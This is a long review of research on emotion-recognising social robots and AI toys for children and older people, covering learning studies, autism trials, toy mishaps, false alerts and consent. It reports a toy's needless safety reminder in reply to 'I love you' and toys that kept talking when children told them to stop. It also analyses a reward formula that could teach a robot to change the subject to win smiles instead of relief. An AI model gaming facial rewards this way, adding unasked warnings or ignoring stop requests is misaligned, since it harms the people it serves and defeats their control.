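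The researchers gave the pupils a 12-question test before and after, and coded their remarks from video. They were most interested in what they called meaningful conversations, in which a pupil objected to something or took a stand, such as "I disagree, without industry you cannot progress." These made up 25% of the coded remarks with the empathic robot, 12% with the plain robot and 18% with no robot. The counts, calculated from the percentages and the test statistic, are 39, 14 and 22.

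| Group | Pupils | Sessions | Test score before | Test score after | Meaningful conversations per session | Per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic robot | 22 | 11 | 9.29 | 7.90 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Plain robot | 20 | 10 | 9.20 | 8.30 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| No robot | 21 | 7 | 9.33 | 8.38 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

Alves-Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the empathic robot encouraged discussion, but the plain robot may instead have discouraged it. Groups with no robot had almost as many meaningful conversations per session as groups with the empathic one, although they had three pupils instead of two. The statistical test also treated all 393 coded remarks as independent when they came from only 28 groups, so one argumentative pair could have shifted the result considerably.

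It is also unclear which of the empathic robot's features mattered. It estimated the group's mood, but it also followed pupils more accurately with its gaze, adjusted its voice to theirs, and used extra behaviours learned from human operators, none of which the plain robot did. The same problem applies to Sun and colleagues' language-model tutor, which improved engagement and learning compared with a plain robot but had a memory and gestures as well as emotion recognition. It was also tested with college students rather than children.

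Test scores fell in all three groups of the Portuguese experiment, with no significant difference between them. Scores fell even without a robot, so the robot cannot explain the drop. The second test used different questions, which may have been harder for these pupils even though they had been piloted with other children. The pupils may also have been tired after an hour.

This matters for the project's two-month study, in which Alves-Oliveira and colleagues followed another 18 pupils through four sessions with the empathic robot. Their average score fell from 9.00 to 6.89 after the first session, then recovered slightly to 7.28 by the end. The researchers describe this as no significant learning gain, although both later scores were significantly lower than the first. There was no comparison group, so the fall is not evidence that the robot did harm, but the study does not support the idea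 that an empathic robot teaches better over time. By the last session, pupils upgraded more buildings and skipped more turns to let earlier choices take effect. The researchers see this as more thoughtful planning, but pupils could have learned it simply by playing the game four times.

The robot had no access to what the pupils said to each other, so it could respond when a pupil looked bored but not when one misunderstood how solar power works. This limited how much its empathy could help them learn.

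*Social Robot Tutoring for Child Second Language Learning* (Kennedy, 2016) reports a related experiment that varied how sociably a robot spoke. Children noticed the difference but learned no more from the more sociable robot. They improved with both versions and remembered almost everything a week later.

### Winning back a child's attention

Emotional adaptation might help most at particular moments, such as when a child starts to lose interest. Schodde, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Adapt, Explain, Engage*, tested this idea with 40 children aged four to seven learning a second language. Their robot adjusted its behaviour or the task to the child's mental and emotional state, and explained the change aloud. Schodde and colleagues report that the children benefited from the adaptation and that the explanations helped slower learners in particular. When a child began to disengage, the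 robot re-engaged them in 76% of cases.

Young children often look away and come back by themselves, so the 76% who returned should be compared with the share who would have done so without the robot's response. If that share is 60%, the robot accounts for only 16 percentage points. Re-engagement was also associated with a higher learning gain, but children who are easy to win back may already be keener learners. And since the robot adapted to what a child knew as well as to how the child felt, the results may be due to an easier task.

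A simple change to the design would give an answer. Each time the robot detects that a child is drifting off, it could in effect toss a coin and either try to re-engage the child or carry on as normal. Telling a return rate of 76% from one of 60% would take about 130 lapses of each kind:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.76 × 0.24 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.16² ≈ 129

Forty children would provide that many lapses in attention if each drifted off six or seven times, but the researchers would need somewhat more than forty children because one child's lapses tend to resemble each other. The method would also work with robots for older people, who lose interest in conversations too.

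### Autistic children

Much of the large literature on robots for autistic children has little to do with emotional adaptation. Some studies test only emotion recognition. In *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (2025), a NAO robot called each child's name 12 times during a few minutes of free play. Researchers used the recordings to develop emotion recognition software, but the robot followed a fixed routine whatever the child felt. The home study by Shi and colleagues likewise measured how well software could estimate feelings and did not test whether acting on the estimates helped.

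In other studies the child, rather than the robot, has to recognise emotions. *Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026) notes that reviews repeatedly find that most studies involve children and judge success by whether they can identify posed expressions, and that the gains carry over poorly to everyday settings once the robot has gone.

There is little direct evidence that emotional adaptation helps children. *The use of Artificial Intelligence for Intervention and Assessment* (2025), a review, describes a 2020 study in which Fachantidis and colleagues used a robot that sensed autistic children's emotional state and posture. The robot changed its expressiveness, movements and way of communicating in response. Children paid attention to it for longer than to earlier robots that did not adapt. But the newer robot may also have differed in other ways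 that held their attention, and longer attention to a robot does not show that children got better at dealing with people.

Stolarz and colleagues found no proof that a robot that displays its own emotions helps in autism therapy, and they pass on a concern that emotional adaptation could overwhelm the children. They favour robots that adjust a game's difficulty and their own social behaviour, for example by encouraging a child who is losing interest. Some of the systems they reviewed ask a therapist to approve each action before the robot takes it. The therapist could then catch a misreading, but would have less attention for the child.

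The most informative recent trial concerns a robot that apparently does not recognise emotions at all. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, studied 40 autistic children aged five to nine in China who already had a Qrobot, a talking desktop penguin, at home. It has a camera, but the researchers list no emotion recognition among its features. They randomly assigned half the families to keep the robot for eight weeks and half to put it away. These are the average scores at the start and end:

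| Measure | Kept the robot | Put the robot away | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, rated by guardians | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 | Lower |
| Social motivation, rated by guardians | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 | Higher |
| Empathy, rated by guardians | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 | Higher |
| Reading emotions from pictures of eyes | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 | Higher |

Children who kept the robot became less anxious, but those whose families put it away became more interested in people and better at reading emotions. All four differences at the end were statistically significant. One boy could correctly answer the robot's questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried. A girl whose family had put the robot away covered her mother with a blanket and told her to rest.

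Other things changed at home while the robot was absent. Of the 18 guardians in that group whose results could be analysed, 11 said that adults in the family had started doing more with the child, such as reading or playing outdoors. Nine also reported more time with tablets or television. The extra company could account for much of the improvement. Guardians also supplied most of the scores and knew whether the robot was still there. The eye test result is harder to dismiss because the children took the test themselves.

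Meng and colleagues had no comparison group of children who had never owned the robot, so the improvement still has two possible explanations. The robot may have been holding the children back, or it may have taught them things that they began to use with people once it was gone. Social motivation scores fell among the children who kept the robot, which supports the first explanation, at least for that outcome.

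Emotional adaptation could make this trade-off better or worse. A robot that responded well to a child's feelings would probably be better company, which might make it even harder for parents and playmates to compete. But it could also be designed to encourage the child to spend time with other people. For example, if the child looked pleased with a drawing, the robot could suggest showing it to Dad. The trial did not include either kind of robot.

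### Smiles, attention and learning

Designers who reward a robot for children's smiles and lively faces assume that these expressions accompany learning. In *Impact of Interaction Context on the Student Affect-Learning Relationship in Child-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Park and colleagues tested that assumption with 40 children aged five to seven. Each child and a Tega robot took turns finding objects that matched words such as "crimson" and "aquatic". For 21 children, Tega acted as a tutor that explained the words and was always right. For the other 19, it acted as a fellow learner that guessed, was right 40% of the time and asked the child for help.

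Children's faces were livelier with the fellow-learner robot, which produced stronger readings than the tutor robot on 13 of the software's 30 measures, including attention and engagement. The tutor produced a stronger reading only for fear. Yet the children learned more from the tutor, an average of 3.57 new words against 1.95 (p = 0.032), so their faces were a poor guide to which robot taught better.

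The fellow learner did less well than might have been expected. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025) sets out the case for letting children teach a robot, which is that having to organise and explain material makes them think about it more deeply. But children cannot explain a word like "azure" until they know what it means, and those paired with the fellow learner in Chen and colleagues' game had to work out the meanings by trial and error.

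The same expression also meant different things at different moments. These are some of the correlations with word learning among children who played with the fellow learner:

| Expression, as labelled by the software | When it appeared | Correlation with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feeling (valence) | Throughout the robot's turn | +0.30 |
| Pleasant feeling (valence) | When the robot got an answer right | −0.30 |
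| Smile | When the child got an answer right | −0.27 |
| Contempt | When the robot picked an object | +0.31 |

The children who looked contemptuous probably weren't feeling contempt, and Chen and colleagues suggest they were busy judging the robot's guesses. They also cite research in which people smiled out of frustration. The team examined 450 combinations of expression and moment in each group, and summarised each in several ways, so some of the correlations will be due to chance. But if even a few of the reversals are real, a robot that always treats a smile as a reward will sometimes learn the wrong lesson. Both earlier Tega studies, which Breazeal co-wrote along with this paper, used reward formulas with fixed weights of this kind.

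Liking a robot doesn't guarantee more learning either. *ELLA* (2026), which describes a storytelling robot for the home, cites an experiment in which children aged four to six strongly preferred a robot but learned about as much from it as from an adult or a tablet over two sessions. That preference could still lead to more learning over a year if it kept children practising after they had grown bored with the tablet, but two sessions are too few to tell.

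Part of the confusion is that "engagement" can mean engagement with the task or with the robot. De Haas, Vogt and colleagues (2022) separate the two and consider it unclear whether either helps or hinders learning. A child looking happily at Tega's face may be ignoring the Spanish word on the tablet. In the 2019 Tega study, engagement and vocabulary rose together, but well-matched stories could have caused both. If so, making the children smile more would not have taught them more words.

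### Comfort and care

Much less is known about whether these robots comfort children. According to *Yeah, I Can Play That* (2026), a paper on robots in kindergartens, previous research has focused mainly on cognitive and language outcomes. The Chicago robots described earlier taught children to settle disputes but did not adapt to the children's feelings.

The Qrobot trial offers the best evidence that a robot can make children calmer. Besides the lower anxiety scores, one guardian said a boy who used to cry and scream for over half an hour now calmed down in about twenty minutes. The children's own anxiety scores fell even further, from 64 to 40, while scores barely changed among those without the robot. The researchers treat that figure cautiously because many of the children were very young and needed someone to read them the questions. Putting the robot away did not seem to cause lasting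 distress. One child asked where it was a few times but adapted after about a week.

The researchers think that predictable robots are calming because they demand little. If so, emotional adaptation has a drawback that tutoring experiments would not reveal. A robot that changes its manner according to a child's face is less predictable, and when it misreads the face, the change will seem to happen for no reason. That could unsettle a child who relies on the robot always being the same.

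Parents raised a similar point in *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026), which reports discussions with people who support children with developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with learning and using language, and with people who support children displaced from their homes. Parents of children with the language disorder warned that a child might misread a flat expression on a robot's face, and wanted the face to look consistently positive. A robot that mirrors a child's sadness would go against that advice. Participants also wanted a person on hand who could step in if a child became distressed and tell the robot to wind down when the child had had enough.

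None of the experiments described here tested whether a robot that recognises distress soothes an upset child better than one that does not. Researchers cannot ethically make small children miserable, but they could study distress that occurs anyway, such as when a parent leaves a child at nursery. They could randomly assign children to a robot that responds to their feelings, an equally friendly robot that ignores them, or a favourite soft toy, with a familiar adult within reach. The useful measurements would be how long each child cried and whether the child then went to the adult.

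## What happens when the robot gets a feeling wrong

The University of Cambridge's study of Gabbo, the talking soft toy described earlier, contains the fullest record of a companion robot mishandling real feelings. Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre released the study on 13 March 2026, according to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026).

### Two replies from Gabbo

Gibson and Goodacre surveyed early-years educators, then held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo at children's centres in London, focusing on families from disadvantaged areas. Afterwards they interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to prompt conversation.

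According to Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns*, the toy Gabbo misheard a three-year-old's "I'm sad" as "you're sad" and replied that it was a "happy little bot". The reply would make sense as reassurance to a child worried about the toy, but the boy had no way of knowing that Gabbo had misheard him. The University of Cambridge account notes that the reply may have signalled that his sadness was unimportant.

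The reply to "I love you", which included a reminder about guidelines, probably had a different cause. The toy seems to have repeated the wording of a safety rule that should have stayed out of the conversation. Gibson told Dezeen that guardrails are important but that this was perhaps "an instance of overcompensation". Gibson doesn't want the toy to say it loves the child either. Instead, it could call the remark sweet, explain that it is "just a toy and a bot" without feelings like the child's, and offer a hug. No one can say whether that reply works until families have tried it.

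Better face reading would have fixed neither problem. At most, the toy could have detected that the boy's sad expression didn't match the words its speech recognition had produced, and it would then have needed a rule for checking such mismatches. Speech recognition that works for three-year-olds would have helped him more, and the five-year-old needed a safety message in words a child could follow.

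Curio, which makes Gabbo, told the BBC that using AI in children's products "carries a heightened responsibility". Sim also reports that Curio says it builds its toys around "parental permission, transparency, and control", and that it considers further research a top priority. Parental control is useful, but it does not determine what a toy should say to a sad child when no parent is listening.

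The researchers kept the study small so they could watch the play closely. A study of fourteen children can show that such replies happen, but not how often. A play session also can't show whether a child who gets a dismissive reply from a toy later confides less in toys or in people.

Other research adds little evidence. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four databases, and only seven of 346 results qualified. It found little or no evidence about the toys' effects on young children's development or mental health. Spichak (2026) reports in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that all seven studies date from 2019 to 2022, and that companies sold an estimated 22 million AI toys worldwide in 2025.

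### Missed distress and false cheer

Researchers filmed the toy Gabbo failing to respond to the three-year-old's distress and to other apparently important statements about feelings. Goodacre worries that children will confide in toys instead of adults, but the researchers have not observed this.

The evidence that robots miss distress in older people is mostly inferred. Faces show so few feelings reliably that a robot watching a resident's face must miss many of them, but the trials of companion robots did not record what happened to residents afterward. These misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. A nurse who responds to a false alarm can see that it was false, but when a robot misses someone's grief, nobody is alerted. A maker that relies on complaints to find errors will therefore hear much more about false alarms.

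Researchers have also observed false cheer, in which a robot is jolly at the wrong moment. The fullest account is in a second study of Curio's toys, *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026). In two sessions, eight children aged 6 to 11 played with Gabbo and two similar toys, Grem and Grok. The children were friendly at first, and one hugged a toy when it said its favourite number was seven. As the toys kept failing to follow the conversation, some children began calling them "ugly" and "dumb".

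When children teased or threatened the toys, the toys stayed affectionate or apologised. Two boys teased Grok by asking whether it had chocolate on its face, and it told them "my favorite candy is you". When another boy said repeatedly that he wanted to kill Grok, it once misheard him as saying "killing rocks" and gave unrelated information. Software that could recognise hostility might have helped with the teasing, but the reply to the threat again resulted from misheard words.

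Dangol and colleagues worry that toys which accept any treatment may teach children that it is acceptable. This is an inference, and it may be wrong, because children have always mistreated teddy bears and most still learn to treat people differently. A talking toy might have a worse effect than a silent one, since it rewards an insult with a compliment, but two sessions with adults in the room are too little evidence to settle the question.

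Some experimental evidence suggests that mismatched sympathy puts adults off. In *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (2010), 133 people watched videos of a robot whose response to a person's feelings was fitting, neutral or wrong. They trusted the robot less when the response did not fit. But they were judging someone else's conversation, and a lonely person may forgive their own robot more readily than a stranger's.

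### Sadness that isn't there

Software often reports sadness in people who are calm or thinking, as the tests with older people's faces showed. We can only infer that it harms people when a robot wrongly tells them they look sad. In the German study that linked such readings to concentration, a hidden experimenter chose the robot's words, so the robot never told participants they looked sad.

Suppose a robot misreads a woman's expression and says it is sorry she is feeling low, when she is only trying to remember what she had for lunch. A 75-year-old with a good memory would dismiss the remark. But someone with dementia may be unable to check it against her memory of the day, and may start to wonder what has happened to make her sad. If the software mistakes her resting face for sadness, she could hear the same remark every afternoon. If this distressed her, the robot's next reading would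 seem to confirm the first.

A false reading can also affect people who were not in the room. A daughter who reads in a weekly summary that her mother seemed sad on five days out of seven may worry, or ask a doctor to treat depression that her mother does not have. This is only a concern so far, but it is a reason to show relatives what the person said, not just a score.

### Four true alarms and nineteen false ones

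The most predictable harm is the needless alert to staff or family. Take 100 conversations between a robot and care-home residents, in five of which the resident is really distressed. The robot's detector is right 80% of the time, whether the resident is distressed or not. It catches 80% of the five distressed residents, which is four, and wrongly raises the alarm in 20% of the other 95 conversations, which is 19:

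| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident distressed | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Resident not distressed | 19 | 76 | 95 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Only four of the 23 alerts, or 17%, are right. In a home where 30 residents each talk to a robot once a day, a nurse would get about seven alerts a day, of which roughly one would be real. If each alert took ten minutes, she would spend nearly an hour a day on false alarms, leaving about two minutes less for each resident.

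The detector would have to be much more accurate to solve this. If 5% of conversations involve distress, half of the alerts are right only when the detector correctly classifies 95% of conversations with distress and 95% of those without it. Making the detector stricter would also reduce false alarms. If it caught only three of the five distressed residents but raised the alarm in only 5% of the other conversations, the nurse would get about eight alerts, three of them real. However, the distress of two residents would go unnoticed, rather than one.

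The detector's errors are not random, which limits the benefit of waiting for a second reading before raising an alert. If they were random, requiring two readings in a row would cut the 19 false alarms to about four. But if the software misreads a woman's calm face as sad, it will probably do so again a minute later. She may account for many of the 19 false alarms on her own, so the staff will learn to ignore alerts about her. They may then ignore an alert when she really is distressed.

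These figures are illustrative because the share of conversations that involve real distress varies between homes. For a resident who has just been bereaved, that share might be half, and four in five alerts would then be correct. So a detector that is nearly useless for monitoring a whole home could still be worth having for one resident during a bad month.

### Smiles instead of relief

A robot that learns from people's faces could learn to make them smile without making them feel any better. Nobody in the studies described so far has observed a robot doing this with a distressed person, so the harm is inferred from how the rewards work.

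Tega's first reward formula could do harm in a robot that talks to older people. A widow might speak quietly about her husband, with a valence of −40 and an engagement score of 20. If the robot listens and her face does not change, the reward is 24. If it tells a joke and she smiles politely, raising her valence to +40 and her engagement to 50, the reward is 58. After enough such exchanges, the robot would change the subject whenever she mentioned him. The formula leaves out anything that happens after the conversation, such as whether she sleeps better for having talked about him.

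A designer could instead reward the robot for relief, for example by asking the widow an hour later whether the talk had helped. The robot would then learn very slowly, because it would get one answer a day instead of thousands of facial readings. A simpler precaution is to stop it from learning from any conversation in which it has detected distress.

### Carers who check less

A robot's mistakes cost more when people rely on it to be right. Suppose that staff notice three in five cases of distress on their ordinary rounds, and the robot catches four in five. If their misses are independent, at least one of them will notice:

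1 − (0.4 × 0.2) = 92% of cases

If the home cuts the rounds because it has the robot, the share falls to 80%. If, in addition, most alerts are false and staff respond to only half of them, the share falls to 40%, below the 60% the home managed before it bought the robot.

This harm is unproven because the trials did not measure whether carers check less once a robot is in the room. Some evidence suggests that a robot's faults may reduce people's trust less when the robot talks well. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022), people trusted a faulty robot significantly less than a working one when both were silent, but not when both could speak (p = 0.179). The talking robots also scored higher for likeability and intelligence. The non-significant result does not show that speech removed the loss of trust, and trust in a robot is not a measure of how often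 a nurse looks in. Even so, language models have given companion robots fluent speech, which is a poor guide to whether the robots have understood anyone.

In the German study, Yamamoto and colleagues found the older participants more wary because they considered the robot less reliable than a person. The people most likely to over-rely on a robot may therefore be people outside the room, such as a manager reading a log that shows no alerts. In the example above, when the robot sends no alert, the chance that a resident is distressed falls from 5% to 1.3%. Over 210 conversations a week, the robot would still miss about two cases of distress.

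### When the service ends

Users also come to rely on companion robots, which a company can switch off. Moxie was a small talking robot with an animated face, made for children aged 5 to 10. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reports that it analysed speakers' emotions from their faces and used a language model to talk. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because its lead investor had pulled out. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reports that the company offered no refunds on the $799 robots, which could not hold a conversation without the company's servers.

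Parents posted videos of children crying as they said goodbye to Moxie. Popular Science describes another in which an owner named Heather asked Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie agreed, saying "that way we can keep chatting and have fun together". The reply had the right tone for a sad occasion, but it missed the most important fact, which was that Moxie would not be able to chat after the shutdown.

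Embodied then released OpenMoxie, software that lets families run the robot from a computer at home. The company's notice, *OpenMoxie Release*, told owners to install an update before the servers closed, by 30 January 2025 at the latest. It said there was no customer support and directed anyone with questions to a Reddit group and a TikTok video. With OpenMoxie, the robot can keep working after the company's servers close, but only in homes where someone can set it up.

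The children's distress was real, but nobody knows how common it was or how long it lasted. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, found 11 different videos about the shutdown, chose four that showed children in distress, and played them to 72 American adults. The videos are a poor guide to how common distress was, because families with indifferent children had less reason to post one. The autistic children in the Qrobot trial coped well when their families put the robot away, but the robots were still in the house and the parents had chosen when to do it.

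The adults in the survey most often held the company responsible, but many also blamed parents. They split almost evenly on whether the service should have to continue. Supporters wanted basic functions that work without the internet, or a final software update. Opponents asked who would pay a bankrupt company's bills, and some thought the attachment itself was unhealthy. One parent compared the loss to the death of a pet and said parents should help children through it.

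Unlike a pet's death, a shutdown happens to every owner at once, often without warning. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) adds that people around the mourner may not accept that there is anything to grieve. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examined online communities of people who had lost AI companions. It found that users who thought the change was reversible could get stuck in long cycles of trying to fix it, while those who chose to end the relationship themselves found closure more easily. OpenMoxie may have had this drawback, since it gave families who could not get it working a reason to keep trying.

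A person with dementia could have a harder time, though this is an inference. She may forget the explanation and find her robot silent again every morning. A publicly funded ElliQ needs both public money and the company's support, so the service could end if either stops.

Yang and colleagues want makers to show before launch how they would keep a robot running or wind it down, for example with insurance or money held in escrow. According to Popular Science, robots like Moxie probably can't work offline, because they need servers to process each question. A robot could still store a few songs, stories and greetings, so that a child or a resident would at least have something that responds. Good emotion recognition doesn't protect people from losing the robot, and may make the loss worse if it has helped them grow attached.

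### Asking and waiting

Designers have proposed several ways to make misreadings less harmful. The evidence for most of them is indirect.

A robot can ask "How are you feeling?" instead of assuming. The question does little harm if the person is fine, whereas "I'm sorry you're sad" would tell her something false. Asking may also be enough to comfort someone who is upset. *Investigating the relationship between empathy and attribution of mental states to robots* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a fitting response comforted people more than detailed recognition of their feelings did. The robot still has to notice that something may be wrong, but it does not have to work out what it is.

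Asking also filters out false alerts, though it works best for people who want others to know they are distressed. Suppose the robot questions all 23 residents it has flagged, and calls a nurse only if the answer suggests a problem. Two of the four distressed residents admit it, and the other two say they are fine, as Katie did in the scenario described earlier. Of the 19 who are not distressed, two give confusing answers that also trigger a call. The nurse gets four calls instead of 23, and half are for distressed residents. But the robot has missed three of the five distressed residents, one because it never flagged them and two because they hid their distress.

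Some research also supports showing no emotion when the robot is unsure what someone feels. The same 2024 paper cites research in which people preferred virtual agents that showed no emotion to ones that showed the wrong emotion. A plain manner is therefore a safe default in a cheerful conversation, but it is less safe when someone is crying, because silence then looks like indifference.

How sure a robot should be depends on what it is about to do. If B is the good done by responding to real distress, C is the cost of responding when there is none, and p is the chance that the distress is real, responding is worthwhile when:

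p > C / (B + C)

If a needed question does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm, the robot should ask whenever p is above 10%. If a needed visit from a nurse does only three times as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold is 25%. The alerts in the example are right 17% of the time, so they would justify a question but not a visit. The values of B and C are guesses, and a home with more staff would choose different ones. The calculation also needs an accurate estimate of p, which overconfident software will not provide.

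### Correcting the robot and calling a person

Users may find it hard to correct the robot, since the children who played with Curio's toys could not even reliably stop them. The command to end a conversation was "Go to sleep". One boy tried "Go to bed" and then "can you go to bed for like two seconds", but the toy kept offering things to do. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Others said "stop" several times to a toy playing a song they disliked, and some shook it or banged it on the head.

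These children were between 6 and 11, and adults were there to help. A three-year-old or a person with dementia is even less likely to find the right phrase. The robot should therefore accept corrections in ordinary words, and a large button that silences it at once would help people who cannot find any words. The button would stop the mistaken response without identifying the error.

Makers could test some of this before they sell a toy. The Cambridge researchers urge them to try toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists first. For example, a company could record 60 three-year-olds saying they are sad, hurt or frightened, and count how often the toy mishears. If the toy heard all 60 correctly, its true failure rate would probably be below 5%. A similar test could check whether the toy stops when a child tells it to, in whatever words the child chooses.

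The last safeguard is an adult who can hear "I'm sad" when the toy misses it. Gibson and Goodacre advise parents to play alongside their children and keep AI toys in shared family spaces. This needs no new technology and would have worked for the three-year-old if an adult had been listening, but it gives up much of what makers offer busy parents. In *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*, The Childhood Trust adds that regulators should limit toys' ability to affirm friendship, which might make children less likely to take their troubles to a toy.

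A robot can also call someone itself. Children in the Curio study seemed to find it natural to turn to other people when a toy was unkind. Asked to finish a comic strip in which a toy calls an upset child a "cry baby", one girl drew herself confronting the toy and then fetching her sister. But a toy that involves other people can also lose a child's trust. In response to a strip in which a toy reveals a child's secret to the family, one boy drew himself throwing the toy in the trash, and a girl wanted an apology and decided not to tell it any more secrets.

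A child may see a robot that tells her father she is sad in the same way, even if it has read her correctly and he is glad to know. The robot could first ask her, "Shall we tell Dad?" The designer must decide in advance which kinds of distress it should report even if she says no, and she should hear about this before she confides in it.

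## Whether users have agreed to have their feelings read

A girl who says yes when her robot asks "Shall we tell Dad?" has agreed to send one message, but not to have software judge that she is sad or to let the company keep that judgement. Her father may have accepted both months earlier by tapping a button on his phone. The robot may also read the feelings of a friend who comes to play, even though nobody has asked the friend.

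### Three people in front of the robot

Consent is generally valid only if the person has the relevant information, understands it, is free to refuse and can later withdraw consent. For an emotion-aware robot, that information has to include how often the robot misreads emotions, because someone might agree to let it call a nurse when they are sad but not whenever they frown in concentration.

A resident with dementia may understand a nurse's explanation of what the robot does, agree to it, and forget a few hours later that it is watching her. Her agreement may still be valid. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person can make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate her choice, and retaining it only briefly does not disqualify her. That rule works well for an operation, which may be over by the time she forgets. But a robot goes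 on reading her face all week, and she cannot withdraw from something she doesn't know is happening. She may also find it hard to refuse the staff she depends on.

A four-year-old cannot understand who might see an estimate of her mood, so consent depends on the parent who clicked "accept". The parent may not know much either. When the University of Cambridge researchers were choosing a talking toy to study, they found that many toys' privacy practices were unclear or lacked important details. A parent setting up a new toy is unlikely to learn more, and has little freedom to refuse if the toy won't work until someone accepts. The child can stop playing, but that ends the mood reading only if the toy also stops listening, and the children who tried Curio's toys struggled to make them stop.

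Roommates and visitors haven't agreed to have their feelings read, because nobody tells them it is happening. A visitor can go home, but a roommate would have to leave her own bedroom. The robot could ignore everyone except its user, but it would need to tell people apart, usually by storing a template of the user's face or voice, which reduces the user's own privacy. A camera cover and a switch within everyone's reach would protect both the user and the roommate, as long as someone remembers to use them.

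### Proxy consent, assent and asking again

When someone cannot decide alone, a relative or other representative may give proxy consent, which is permission on that person's behalf. In England, a daughter can do this for her mother only if she has a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare or a court has appointed her. Otherwise, whoever provides the care must act in the mother's best interests, which includes considering her past and present wishes and consulting people close to her.

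A daughter may also have interests of her own, since a weekly summary from the robot would reassure her but reduce her mother's privacy. It would help if the daughter decided whether her mother has a robot, while someone who will never see the summaries, such as an independent advocate, advised separately on whether the robot should send them.

A child or a person with reduced capacity can still show willingness, or assent. American rules for research with children require affirmative agreement, and "mere failure to object" does not count. By that standard, a child who plays happily with a robot has assented to playing, but not to emotion reading she doesn't know about. An adult could tell her, "Teddy looks at your face to guess how you feel. Is that OK?" A four-year-old can say no even if she understands only part of the question.

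People who can't explain a refusal may show it by turning their chair away or putting a cushion over the robot. A robot designed to win back attention, like the language tutor described earlier, would treat this as a lapse in attention and try to correct it. Designers should limit the robot to one attempt, and staff should treat repeated turning away as a refusal, even if a resident's daughter has signed a consent form.

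Capacity to consent also changes, sometimes between morning and evening. If a carer brings the robot for 15-minute sessions, she can ask the resident each time. If the robot is always on, there is no obvious time to ask, so the home would need to review consent on fixed dates, perhaps every three months and after any hospital stay. A person in the early stages of dementia can also record her wishes in advance, for example that nurses may see alerts about her mood but her son may not. Such wishes deserve weight, but her current reactions matter more if she once welcomed the robot and now cries whenever it speaks.

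### Being recorded and being read

Agreeing to a camera is not the same as agreeing to everything a company can do with the pictures. Each step below adds something that a resident might reasonably refuse:

| Step | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The camera films her face | Someone could watch the film later |
| Inferring | Software scores her face as negative | A claim she never made, which may be wrong |
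| Storing | The score stays in a log for a year | Bad afternoons, or misread ones, become a trend |
| Sharing with staff | A nurse gets an alert | Possible help, but she can no longer keep her mood to herself |
| Sharing with family | Her son gets a weekly summary | Worry, arguments or unwanted visits |
| Use by the company | Engineers train the next robot on her data | A benefit to the company that may never reach her |

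A robot can also read feelings without recording anyone. It could score each video frame for emotion, adjust its voice and delete the picture at once. Its maker could truthfully promise that it never records a resident, even though it estimates her mood all day. A baby monitor, by contrast, transmits pictures but draws no conclusions from them. A consent form that mentions only cameras and microphones therefore omits the estimating of feelings, which people may mind most.

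Emotional adaptation needs very little storage, since Ryan chooses its expression from only the last 30 frames. If someone used it for 15 minutes a day and it kept every score, it would have about 3.3 million of them after a year. The older scores might help researchers, doctors or engineers, but the robot doesn't need them to choose its expression. Each of those uses needs its own explanation and switch, because a single "accept" button makes a person who wants a responsive companion agree to all of them.

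Inference can also reveal things that people do not know about themselves. For example, the Chinese ministries' proposal would screen older people for dementia by the emotion in their voices. A woman who agreed to have a robot that talks to her has not consented to being diagnosed by it, and she might have wanted to hear the diagnosis from a doctor.

### What older people, parents and carers want

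*The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies in which people used robots in their own homes. It cites earlier research showing that people at home put privacy and safety first and often want strong control over how they interact with a robot. It also cites evidence that family members and visitors affect how people use one. But the reviewers found that the field had paid limited attention to ethics and law, and that developers had rarely designed the robots together with users.

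These studies are therefore weak evidence of what people think about emotion data. Someone who dislikes cameras may not mind a robot that detects sadness in her voice, or may mind it much more than a camera. Some of the studies also recruited only older adults who were comfortable with technology, and they may be more relaxed than other older people about having their feelings read. The reviewers found that the studies did too little to involve other people affected by the robots, so they don't establish what carers want either.

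Many parents in the Cambridge study worried about what the toy might be recording and where the recordings would go. Jenny Gibson said that focus groups kept returning to the point that "people do not trust tech companies to do the right thing". Yet one enthusiastic parent told the researchers, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." Perhaps that parent assumed that somebody had checked the toy before it went on sale.

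Nursery staff might have to explain such a toy to parents, but nearly half of the early-years practitioners in the Cambridge survey did not know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children, and 69% said their sector needed more guidance. Children care about privacy too, as those in the Curio study showed when they imagined a toy telling their secrets.

### When the owner dies

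A companion robot may outlive its user, and what she told it may remain in its memory or on a company's servers. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) describes research in Canada that asks older people what should happen then. Clara Xie, the doctoral student running the study, said she is doing it because "we don't know the answers."

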